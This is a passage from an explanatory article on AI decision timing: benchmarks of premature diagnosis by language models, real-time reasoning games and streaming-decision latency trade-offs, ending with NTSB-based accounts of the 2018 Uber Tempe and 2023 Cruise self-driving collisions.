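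This procedure favours cases with an obvious turning point. The researchers had 7,472 usable questions before they marked the sufficient point, and only 1,810 remained after that step and the later checks. The standard is also stricter than the one physicians use, since they often treat a patient while other diagnoses remain possible. A diagnosis with a 90% chance of being right would still count as early.

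Most early submissions were not good bets, though. The nine models submitted early in 15.8% to 99.1% of cases, and these early diagnoses were right only 10% to 47% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, almost never waited long enough. Larger and newer models generally waited longer. The two Kimi models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash submitted early least often, but each left about a third of cases without a diagnosis.

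### Thinking longer while waiting less

The researchers also ran seven of the models with thinking mode on, letting them reason before each decision to wait or submit. Early submissions rose to between 94.1% and 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and the accuracy of its submitted diagnoses fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Imprecise marking can't explain this, because the rate with thinking on was still at least 85.5% for every model when the researchers excused submissions up to two findings early.

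In sequential sampling terms, these models used more computation on each observation but collected fewer observations. After reasoning, the six Qwen models gave almost all the probability to one of the ten diagnoses, but the diagnoses they submitted were right only 11% to 38% of the time. The researchers measured these probabilities after the model had written its reasoning, which may already have named a diagnosis, so some of this certainty could reflect the text. Even so, a model that is nearly certain after reasoning has little reason to wait for the next finding.

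The prompt may also have encouraged early answers. It told the models to wait while more than one diagnosis remained possible, but it also told them that they didn't need every piece of evidence and that this was "not a real clinical workup". Both modes used the same stopping rule, so the rule can't explain why thinking made the problem worse.

### What the models would have seen

Feng and colleagues tested whether the missing evidence would have changed the early diagnoses. For each case that a model had submitted early with thinking off, they gave the model the findings up to the sufficient point in a new session, without its earlier diagnosis, and measured which of the ten candidates it now ranked most likely.

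Among the cases where the early diagnosis had been wrong, the models ranked the correct one first in 49.2% to 78.4% once they had sufficient evidence, depending on the model. In these cases, the model could identify the disease but had stopped before the evidence arrived. In the rest, between about a fifth and a half of the errors, it still ranked a wrong diagnosis first, so waiting for that evidence wouldn't have corrected them.

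Some models submitted a diagnosis one finding before the decisive evidence. In these cases, their first choice after seeing the next finding was correct 19.7 to 33.3 percentage points more often than the diagnosis they had submitted.

Ranking a diagnosis first in a test isn't the same as submitting it, so the researchers also ran an intervention that they call Natural Gate. It restarts each early case from the beginning and works as follows:

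1. If the model tries to submit a diagnosis before the sufficient point, the software treats this as a decision to wait and supplies the next finding.
2. The software leaves the blocked diagnosis out of the conversation, so the model doesn't see its own earlier guess.
3. At the sufficient point, the software stops blocking. It doesn't tell the model that anything has changed, and the model may submit or keep waiting.

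| Model | Cases submitted early | Accuracy of early diagnoses | Accuracy on the same cases with the gate | Gain over all 1,050 cases, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 19.4% | 67.8% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 32.6% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 32.6% | 76.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 43.2% | 81.4% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 |
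| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 37.2% | 69.4% | 7.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8% | 45.8% | 79.5% | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 45.5% | 77.0% | 5.3 |

The gate raised accuracy by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points on the cases each model had submitted early. It turned correct diagnoses into wrong or missing ones in only 1.9% to 6.2% of these cases. This is strong evidence that stopping early caused many of the errors, because the researchers changed when the model could commit but kept the patient, findings and candidate diagnoses the same.

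The gains depend on conditions that a hospital can't reproduce. The software had advance information about when the evidence would be sufficient, and waiting carried no penalty. On average, the evidence became sufficient at finding 21.3 of 25.6, probably because case reports tend to lead up to a decisive test. A model that always waited for the last finding would never have submitted early, and would have read only about four more findings than it needed. The benchmark therefore favors waiting, but doesn't measure whether a model can judge which further tests are worth doing.

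### Order and misleading findings

A model that stops early bases its diagnosis on whichever findings come first. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the sufficient point, the outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, either to a different diagnosis or between a diagnosis and none. When a model reached the sufficient point in both orders, the outcomes differed in only 3.6% to 20.6% of comparisons. These are different sets of cases, but the gap suggests that early stopping accounts for much of the sensitivity to order.

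Waiting for all the evidence doesn't fully protect a model from a misleading early finding. In 318 cases, the researchers added an invented finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis, in a weak version and a strong one. When the finding came early, accuracy was 1.0 to 26.7 points lower with the strong version than with the weak one. Even after all the genuine evidence had arrived, the models gave the wrong diagnosis 4.4 to 12.5 points more probability with the strong version.

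### A control that doesn't know the answer

Feng and colleagues also built a control system that works without a marked sufficient point. It retrieves notes from other case reports on how to tell similar diseases apart. After the model proposes a diagnosis, it reviews the proposal in a separate session, where it must quote findings from the patient's record that support that diagnosis over the alternatives. Software checks that the quotations are exact, and the diagnosis goes through only if the review finds no important gap.

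With this system, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.6%, and the share of cases it submitted early fell from 50.2% to 14.9%. The retrieved notes contributed more than the review. On a sample of 200 cases, removing the notes lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points across the five models tested, and removing the review lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting figures don't match those from the earlier experiment. For example, Kimi-K2.6 submitted early in 17.0% of cases in the earlier experiment and 49.6% in this one.

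### Septic shock and a missing blood count

In those experiments, the next finding arrived whether or not the model asked for it, but physicians have to decide which tests to order. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in 32 models with 20 invented cases, mostly of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first presentation to long-term treatment. On each turn, the model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan for that round.

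One patient, a 78-year-old man in an emergency department, had fever, cough, worsening fatigue, breathlessness, a poor appetite and signs of septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, committed to a diagnosis of septic shock from pneumonia on its first turn. It proposed oxygen, fluids, antibiotics and, if necessary, a drug to raise his blood pressure.

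The man had acute leukaemia. A blood count would have shown a severe shortage of normal blood cells, along with blasts, the immature cells typical of the disease. The model listed a blood count in its plan but committed to a diagnosis without requesting the result. In the same round, 22 of the 32 models diagnosed acute leukaemia.

The diagnosis meets all three conditions for premature commitment. The blood count was available, would very probably have changed the diagnosis, and would have taken one turn to get. The model's instructions also included a hint that a real emergency physician wouldn't get, that the test was about blood diseases. In an ordinary emergency department, pneumonia without leukaemia would be a far more likely explanation.

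Claude Opus 4.6, which assessed the reasoning traces, rated the missed diagnosis as a severe error but called the sepsis plan clinically appropriate. In a real hospital, staff would take blood and start treatment at almost the same time, but the benchmark made the model choose between requesting a result and committing to a plan. If physicians had followed the plan, the blood count would have come back soon afterwards and probably revealed the leukaemia.

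The white blood cell count could also have affected the choice of antibiotics. Patients with very few white blood cells normally need a drug that covers *Pseudomonas*, a dangerous group of bacteria, but the model's plan included one only if the patient seemed to be at risk. A sensible approach would have been to start broad treatment at once and keep the diagnosis open until the count came back.

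Models in this benchmark often failed to correct an early mistake. In 65.6% of cases where the first-round diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, the final one was too. Braitsch and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression. But some of the failures reflect the harder standard of the final round, which required a much more detailed diagnosis. Even when the first-round diagnosis was correct, the final one was wrong or incomplete about half the time.

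Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal that a test is missing, because reasoning can be well argued from the available evidence and still omit the result that would have overturned its conclusion. In 17 models with full reasoning traces, 91% of the traces scored as high-quality clinical reasoning, but average accuracy across all 32 models was only 56.3%.

### When waiting is the worse mistake

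Someone in septic shock can die within hours, so physicians give antibiotics before they know which organism is responsible. Similarly, when they suspect acute promyelocytic leukaemia, which can cause fatal bleeding, they start a drug called ATRA without waiting for the genetic test that confirms the diagnosis.

The 78-year-old man's second round shows how a model can misuse this rule. Qwen3 Next 80B had correctly diagnosed acute leukaemia in the first round. It then decided he might have the promyelocytic form, reasoned that treatment couldn't wait for the genetic test, and proposed ATRA instead of the standard treatment. According to the assessment by Claude Opus 4.6, markers on the leukaemia cells were already strong evidence against that form. Urgency was a good reason to act before the pending result, but the model had overlooked the markers.

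Even outside emergencies, tests cost money, take time and sometimes cause harm, such as bleeding from a biopsy. Braitsch and colleagues write that physicians should choose each test for its expected effect on treatment, which is close to the rule for deciding when a check is worth doing. Their benchmark doesn't penalize models for ordering useful tests, however. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69, but this doesn't show that ordering every test would be good medicine. The extra requests may not even have caused the higher accuracy, since a more capable model may be better at both choosing and interpreting tests. Kimi K2 Thinking averaged only 4.2 requests in the first round, compared with 7.5 across all models, and still scored slightly above average overall.

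A cautious model can also fail by never reaching a diagnosis. When Feng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 without their control system, it submitted early in only 11.3% of cases but gave no diagnosis in 59.8%, and its accuracy was 34.2%. With the system, accuracy rose to 85.3%, the largest gain of the five models. Opus improved mainly because it answered more often. Cases without a diagnosis fell to 8.4%, while early submissions barely changed, at 10.9%.

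Asking more questions doesn't always help either. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on interviews with simulated patients who had one to four conditions each. The models could ask up to 20 questions and had to name every condition. None identified the exact set in more than 10% of interviews. They tended to pursue the diagnosis suggested by the patient's opening complaint, and when the researchers made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions, most of the diagnoses it added were wrong.

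The missing information was still valuable. Gemini-3.8-Flash gave exactly the right diagnosis for 76% of single-condition patients in one group when it had the full record, but for 22% when it had to interview the patient. In a separate experiment on respiratory diseases, Kesmen and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with a simple decision tree that always chose the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. GPT-5.6 asked more questions than the tree but got less information from them.

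## Decisions in settings that change while the model thinks

In nearly all the tests so far, such as sums and case reports, the right answer stayed the same however long the model took. In a game, a market or a live phone call, the situation can change while the model thinks for ten minutes, and its conclusion may then be out of date.

### Games that keep moving

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three small games that continue while a language model thinks. In Freeway, the model crosses eight lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that disappears after a while. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a scripted partner that works independently.

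Most test environments advance only when the model has chosen a move. These games advance one step each time the model has written a fixed number of tokens, set between 4,000 and 32,000, even if it hasn't chosen a move. When it hasn't, the snake or the road-crosser keeps going in the same direction and the cook stands still. The games count tokens instead of seconds so that the computer's speed doesn't affect the result.

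The researchers compared a quick agent with a planning agent. The quick agent used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a long reasoning trace, and chose one move per step. The planning agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which could think for several steps and then carry out a series of moves. A third design, AgileThinker, ran both models together. Each agent played 32 times in each setting, and scores ran from 0 to 1, the best result in any run. These are averages over the three games:

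| Setting | Quick agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy games, 8,000 tokens per step | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Hard games, 8,000 tokens per step | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Medium games, 32,000 tokens per step | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Medium games, 4,000 tokens per step | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The quick agent always finished in time, so the pace made no difference to it, but it did badly in hard games because it didn't look ahead. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest food and crashed three steps later in a trap it could have predicted. The planning agent detected such traps, but the snake moved forward while R1 was thinking, so the plan was out of date and steered it into a wall.

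R1 performed poorly when its reasoning was cut short to make it faster. With a limit of 4,000 thinking tokens, it scored 0.01, against 0.39 for V3, because it usually had no move to give when it reached the limit. Unlike an anytime algorithm, which always has a result ready, a reasoning trace may contain no usable answer until near its end.

### Using unfinished reasoning

AgileThinker gets something useful out of the trace before it ends. It works as follows:

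1. R1 starts reasoning about the game as it stands, and continues while the game advances.
2. Towards the end of each step, V3 receives the current state of the game along with everything R1 has written so far.
3. V3 chooses the move. Its prompt describes R1's reasoning as guidance from an earlier turn, which V3 may follow or ignore.

This can work because some conclusions in a trace stay true longer than others. The best next move may be wrong one step later, but the speed of the cars in lane 7 stays the same for the whole crossing. In a Freeway trace that Wen and colleagues print, R1 has worked out how far the player must go and how to predict when each car will block the way, but has not yet chosen a move. V3 can apply those conclusions to the player's current position.

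In the Snake game where the quick agent crashed, R1 was still reasoning about the board from two steps earlier. It had already found that eating the nearest food would lead to a collision, and that that food would last long enough to collect later. V3 took this reasoning as input and turned towards safer food.

The experiments don't isolate the benefit of letting the quick agent read the planner's unfinished reasoning. Google keeps Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace private, so in the test with that model the quick agent could read only the planner's finished output. On medium Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, this pair scored 0.26, against 0.12 for the quick agent alone. AgileThinker with the DeepSeek models scored 0.62, against 0.29 for its quick agent alone. Both pairs roughly doubled the quick agent's score, so much of the benefit may come just from combining the two agents. A DeepSeek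 pair limited to finished plans would have been a better comparison.

AgileThinker's performance also depends on how much of each step V3 gets. In a step of 8,000 tokens, it did best when V3 had about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games. With only 500, V3 didn't have enough time to use R1's guidance and choose a good move. With too many, V3 started too early to use R1's latest reasoning and finished before the step ended.

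The researchers write that AgileThinker consistently outperforms agents of a single type, but their figures for Snake include exceptions. The quick agent alone scored higher than AgileThinker in easy games (0.77 against 0.69) and at the fastest pace (0.48 against 0.42), and the planning agent alone scored higher at the slowest pace (0.96 against 0.83). AgileThinker also runs two models at once, so it uses more computation than either agent alone.

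Sometimes the model can think beforehand. The researchers had R1 write a short program that chose each move from the current state of the game. On medium Freeway at 16,000 tokens per step, the program scored 0.96, compared with 0.93 for AgileThinker. Freeway is simple enough for a program to search the possible routes almost instantly. In Snake, where one such program looked only five moves ahead, the same approach scored 0.23.

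AgileThinker's advantage also held when the researchers timed the games with a real clock. It scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked, while the better of the other two agents in each game scored 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57. However, each step lasted six minutes, roughly the time DeepSeek's service took to write 8,000 tokens. The games therefore test how an agent copes when the world changes quickly relative to its thinking, not whether these models could play at a speed a person would enjoy.

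### The share of time a decision is right

Games like these end with a score, but many programs need a correct decision at every moment. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested models inside programs that keep applying the latest answer until a newer one arrives. One example is call-centre software that must pause the recording while a customer reads out card details. If the pause starts two seconds late, the recording will contain some of the digits, even though the model gave the right answer.

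The benchmark has eight invented scenarios: two each for fixing software, working at an assembly station, handling a support call and controlling a presentation by voice. Each scenario has 60 successive states, and the model answers six or seven multiple-choice questions about each state. The benchmark's software combines the answers that apply into one decision, and the decision counts as right only if every part is right. All the rules are in the text the model reads, and a separate program applies them to work out the correct decision. The correct decision changes at least 20 times in every scenario.

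The researchers sent the models a new state every two seconds and recorded each answer and its delay. They then recalculated the results for intervals from half a second to eight seconds, using the same answers and delays. The overall score is the share of time that the decision in force was right, averaged over the intervals so that each doubling counts equally.

When delay didn't count, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, gave the right decision 99.9% of the time. When delay counted, its score fell to 49.5%, because an outdated decision was in force 47.4% of the time. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, answered in 0.23 seconds. It was right only 62.4% of the time without counting delay, but its score with delay was 58.5%, higher than Astra's. Most of Jev's errors were wrong judgements, and its decisions were outdated only 3.7% of the time.

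The faster model wasn't always the better one. In one support call, the rules told the agent to return to a customer after four steps on hold. When the hold began, the agent remarked that the customer had "waited long enough already", which didn't count under the rules. In the first of three runs, Jev decided to return immediately, four steps early, so its decision was wrong for about eight seconds. Astra and two other OpenAI models waited for the fourth step, and their typical delay on this call was 2 to 2.5 seconds, so they were wrong for a much shorter time.

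### The cost of delay

The loss from delay follows a simple formula. Suppose that a scenario lasts H seconds and divides into K stretches, and that the right decision changes only from one stretch to the next. A model always answers correctly, but each answer takes effect L seconds late. When a new stretch begins, the program is still applying the decision from the previous one, or has no decision yet if the scenario has just started. After L seconds the right decision takes effect, and it remains right until the stretch ends. The model therefore loses L seconds in every stretch, or KL seconds altogether:

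share of time correct = 1 − KL/H

This holds only if every stretch is longer than L. If the model's answers are right with probability U, then approximately:

share of time correct ≈ U × (1 − KL/H)

The second formula assumes that errors are no more common just after a change and that an outdated wrong answer is seldom right. Neither assumption is exactly true. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna made errors on 11.2% of states within one step of a change and on 4.6% of the others. The approximation is still good. When Lin and Wang multiplied each model's accuracy by the share of time its answers were up to date, the result was at most 2.4 points below the actual score in any of their six main settings.

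Consider a 120-second scenario and two models. The slow one is 90% accurate with a delay of 2.4 seconds, and the fast one is 62% accurate with a delay of 0.23 seconds:

| Stretches in 120 seconds | Slow model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 61% |
| 16 | 61% | 60% |
| 30 | 36% | 58% |

With 10 stretches, the slow model loses 24 seconds to delay but still does much better than the fast model. The fast model overtakes it at 17 stretches, when the right decision changes about every seven seconds. With 30 stretches, the slow model loses 72 seconds. A test that ignores time would rank the slow model first in all these cases.

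Lin and Wang made similar projections from the models' recorded delays. Astra's delay averaged 2.5 seconds, and it was almost always right. For a 120-second scenario with 5, 11 or 22 evenly spaced changes, they projected that its decisions would be right 87.4%, 75.0% and 52.3% of the time. These changes divide the scenario into 6, 12 or 23 stretches, for which the formula gives 87.4%, 74.9% and 52.0%.

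With 40 changes, the formula gives 15%, but the projection is 24.6%. The formula's condition no longer holds because many stretches last only two seconds, less than Astra's delay of two and a half. Missing all of a two-second stretch loses only two seconds, not the full delay. For the same reason, changes that come in bursts do less harm than evenly spaced ones. Grouping 22 changes into four bursts raises Astra's projected accuracy from 52.3% to 60.0%.

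The recalculated results also depend strongly on the pace. Terra is another OpenAI model, tested here with reasoning turned off:

| Seconds between states | Astra | Terra without reasoning | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 41.4% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 52.1% | 61.3% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 71.5% | 60.9% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 76.7% | 61.6% |

Each of the three is best at some pace, so the overall ranking depends on how much weight the fast paces get. Lin and Wang give the range from half a second to one second the same weight as the range from four to eight seconds. If every second had equal weight, Astra would score 67.9% and Jev 60.3%. For a developer who knows how often the right decision changes in a particular program, the score at that pace is more useful than the average.

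### How much of the delay was thinking

Astra's low score may look like the price of too much deliberation, but the model wrote a reasoning trace in only 80 of its 1,440 responses. Most of its delay came from sending the request, processing it on the server and writing the answer. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is a better test of whether deliberation was worth the time:

| Model | Accuracy ignoring delay: with → without reasoning | Typical delay in seconds | Score with delay |
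|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.9% → 43.5% | 2.44 → 1.31 | 45.5% → 30.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.8% → 81.9% | 2.13 → 1.36 | 52.1% → 55.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.3% → 25.6% | 3.66 → 1.44 | 36.6% → 19.4% |

Luna and Haiku did much better with reasoning, even though the delay made more of their decisions outdated. Terra scored 3.4 points higher without reasoning, but that difference is uncertain because its score with reasoning varied by about as much between runs. Turning reasoning off makes sense only for a model that can still make good decisions without it, which Luna and Haiku could not do on these tasks.

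### Fast answers with slow corrections

A program can also send every state to both a fast model and a slow one. The fast model's answer takes effect first, and the slow model's answer replaces it if the two disagree. Lin and Wang tested many such pairs by combining their recordings.

The program needs a rule for corrections that arrive late. In one presentation scenario, the right decision about a video clip changed from pause to play. Jev's correct answer, play, took effect 60.3 seconds into the scenario. A tenth of a second later, Terra's answer arrived. It was pause, which had been right for the previous state. If a late answer can replace any earlier one, the program goes back to pause and stays wrong for almost two seconds. Under the safer rule, a slow answer can replace a fast one only if the slow answer is about the same state or a newer one, so the program ignores Terra's pause.

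The rule for handling late answers matters most when states change quickly. With a new state every second, Jev alone was right 56.7% of the time. Letting Terra's late answers overwrite newer ones lowered this to 49.4%, although Terra was much more accurate than Jev. Under the safer rule, which discards late answers, the pair did exactly as well as Jev alone, because Terra took about two seconds with reasoning on and its answers almost always arrived too late.

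When the state changed every two seconds, the safer rule raised accuracy only from 59.5% to 62.0%. Terra's correction typically arrived after 2.13 seconds, and Jev's answer about the next state replaced it a tenth of a second later. Terra was less accurate with reasoning turned off, but its corrections arrived after about 1.4 seconds and stayed in force longer, so the pair was right 67.3% of the time.

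The best pair over the whole range of paces was Perplexity Decider, a fast model from the search company Perplexity, with Astra as the corrector. The pair scored 69.5%, compared with 63.4% for Perplexity Decider alone and 49.5% for Astra alone. Even the best system in the study therefore had a wrong or outdated decision in force almost a third of the time.

Adding a fast model doesn't always help. Kev-4B, a small open model, was right only 22.1% of the time when delay didn't count. Pairing it with Terra without reasoning gave a score of 43.8%, lower than the 55.5% that Terra got alone, because Kev-4B's wrong answers kept displacing Terra's right ones. Letting slightly older corrections overwrite newer answers raised this pair's score to 46.8%. An old answer from a good model can be better than a new one from a poor model, so the safer rule of keeping the newer answer is best only when the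 fast model is reasonably accurate.

In AgileThinker, R1 advises V3 but never makes the move, so a late conclusion can't directly overwrite a newer decision. V3 can compare the old reasoning with the current state and discard what no longer applies. The pairs in StreamDecisionBench are simpler, because neither model sees the other's work. Lin and Wang also recorded the two models separately, so the results don't include any slowdown from running both at once. The scores don't reflect cost either. At list prices, Astra's 1,440 requests cost $47.65 and Jev's cost $0.22.

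### How fast is fast enough

A developer can also trade accuracy for speed within a single model family. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with the open Qwen2.5 models by choosing among different sizes and storing some of the models' numbers with fewer bits. Smaller and more compressed models answer sooner but make worse decisions.

In a simulated stock market, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, made money, while smaller ones lost money. Storing the largest model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which usually has little effect on answers, cut its delay from 1.30 seconds to 0.80 and raised its return for the day from 17.2% to 23.1%. Storing a fifth of its layers in 4 bits cut the delay to 0.71 seconds and raised the return to 26.5%. With two-fifths of the layers in 4 bits, the delay fell to 0.62 seconds, but the return dropped to 12.9%. Further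 compression ruined the model, and it earned nothing.

The 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.3% with a delay of 0.62 seconds and 12.9% with a delay of 0.39 seconds. Kang and colleagues suggest that a quicker model with poor judgement may lose money faster.

In the fighting game Street Fighter, a 3-billion-parameter model that answered in 0.20 seconds did best. It beat larger models that took 0.35 seconds or more, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered in 0.14 seconds but fought badly. The game accepts only about five actions per second, so a model gains nothing by answering in less than 0.2 seconds.

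The results show that the best compromise between speed and accuracy differs between tasks, but the exact figures are less reliable. The market test covered two stocks on one day, and the main results include only the best compression setting for each model. The simulator gave faster traders better prices under a fixed rule, so the researchers' choice of rule determined how much speed was worth. A return of 26.5% in a day shows how far the simulation is from real trading. In Street Fighter, the best compression setting raised one model's win rate from 72.5% to 80%, a difference of three matches out of 40.

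### Training under time pressure

The systems described so far use models that learned to reason in settings where nothing changed until they acted. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two games that kept moving while it reasoned, Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. At test time, the games advanced every 50 to 400 tokens, much faster than in Real-Time Reasoning Gym.

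The researchers changed the usual training in three ways. The game kept moving during practice, so the model lost reward if it thought for too long. New states appeared in the middle of the model's reasoning, so it could revise a plan before acting on it. The pace also started slow, at 1,600 tokens per step, and increased gradually. The table shows the model's reward in Snake, out of a maximum of 1, as the researchers added these changes one at a time:

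| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New states also appear during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Pace also increases gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Showing the model new states made the largest difference at 200 tokens per step, where it reduced reasoning about an outdated board. At faster paces it helped little until the researchers also increased the pace gradually. They suggest that a model that starts under severe time pressure learns crude habits instead of a good way to play.

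The researchers also counted how the models failed at a Frogger task that they hadn't practised, a round trip across the road. They distinguished between a wrong move and a failure to move in time:

| Training and pace | Made a fatal move | Failed to move in time | Completed the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits, 50 tokens per step | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed thinking budget, 50 tokens | 75.8% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
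| Full method, 50 tokens | 11.7% | 19.0% | 69.3% |
| Fixed thinking budget, 400 tokens | 2.8% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| Full method, 400 tokens | 2.0% | 3.4% | 94.6% |

The model trained in a game that waited for its moves never made a fatal move, but a car always hit it while it was thinking. With a fixed token budget, the model always moved in time, but usually badly. A budget of 400 tokens left enough room for reasoning and worked very well, but at 200 tokens the success rate fell to 27.8%. The full method let the model decide when to stop thinking, so it could reason for longer when it was in no immediate danger.

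Schneider and colleagues also report that their model did much better than AgileThinker. Their version of AgileThinker used the small model that had trained in waiting games, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a pair of large models like V3 and R1 would do. They tested only one model size, in simple two-dimensional games, and measured time in tokens. Their training method also requires control over how fast the world changes, so a developer would have to train a model on a simulated street rather than a real one.

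### When some wrong seconds matter more

StreamDecisionBench counts every wrong second equally, which makes the score easy to calculate but ignores differences in harm. Recording a customer's card number for two seconds could be a serious breach, but it counts the same as the small embarrassment of displaying the wrong slide for two seconds.

The comparison between Astra and Jev depends heavily on this choice. Astra's decisions were wrong 50.5% of the time, almost always because they were outdated. Jev's were wrong 41.5% of the time, mostly because it misjudged the current situation. The two models would do equally badly if a second under a misjudged decision did about 25% more harm than a second under an outdated one. If the difference were larger, Astra would do better. An outdated decision at least suited the situation a few seconds earlier, while a misjudged one may never have suited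 it. In the card example, however, the outdated decision to keep recording causes the breach.

The scenarios are also simpler than real use, which could favour either kind of model. The researchers wrote all the events in advance, so a bad decision doesn't affect what happens next. On a real assembly line, a wrong instruction could lead a worker to fit the wrong part, and later correct instructions would not immediately undo the mistake. A late instruction could leave the worker idle or continuing with the previous step. No human expert checked whether the scenarios' rules are good policy. AI agents checked six of the eight scenarios and found no wrong reference answers.

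The benchmark also covers only decisions that a program can replace a moment later, such as which slide to show. A program can't safely act on a fast answer if the slow model's correction would arrive too late, for example after a payment has gone through or a car has failed to brake in time to avoid a collision. Lin and Wang note that one-time actions such as payments need a different test.

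## Two self-driving car collisions: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never braked hard. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The taxi stopped, wrongly registered a side impact, and started moving again a twentieth of a second later with her underneath. Both systems belong to earlier generations of the technology, but investigators reconstructed their decisions to within fractions of a second.

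### Tempe: how the software lost track of a crossing

The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The software used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It predicted where things would go as follows:

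1. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. It gave most objects a goal based on their class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane.
3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path.
4. If that path crossed the car's, it changed the car's speed or route.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it predicted that they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's movement that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case.

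| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
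| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The woman was walking from left to right across the road the whole time. Each time the software reclassified her, it had only one position for her and predicted that she would stay there. When a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted instead that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles there. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. She kept walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later that route was no longer possible.

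The software therefore had enough evidence several seconds before the impact to show that something was crossing the road, because two positions a second apart are enough to show this, whether the object is a bicycle or a person. The situation was also foreseeable, since Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they had met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

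### The one-second delay

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second delay in braking while the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The delay applied only to emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

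Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because of false alarms. An experimental system sometimes detects hazards that don't exist, and an emergency stop at 45 mph can cause a crash. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The report doesn't attribute those 25 to false alarms, but they show that the test cars were at risk of being rear-ended.

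Rechecking the evidence is worth the time if false alarms are common and waiting adds little risk. But the rule imposed the same wait on every emergency, and a hazard that calls for very hard braking usually leaves the least time. The car travelled about 60 feet during the delay.

After the one-second delay, the software would brake to its permitted maximum only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without trying to reduce the force of the impact. But the software defined an emergency as a situation that the permitted braking couldn't resolve, and after another second of driving, avoiding a collision would usually take even harder braking. The software would therefore brake hard only if the hazard had eased during the delay. In Tempe the hazard hadn't eased, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds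 before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what earlier braking could have achieved. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) when the delay began, about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. With constant braking a over a distance d, a car's speed falls from u to v according to:

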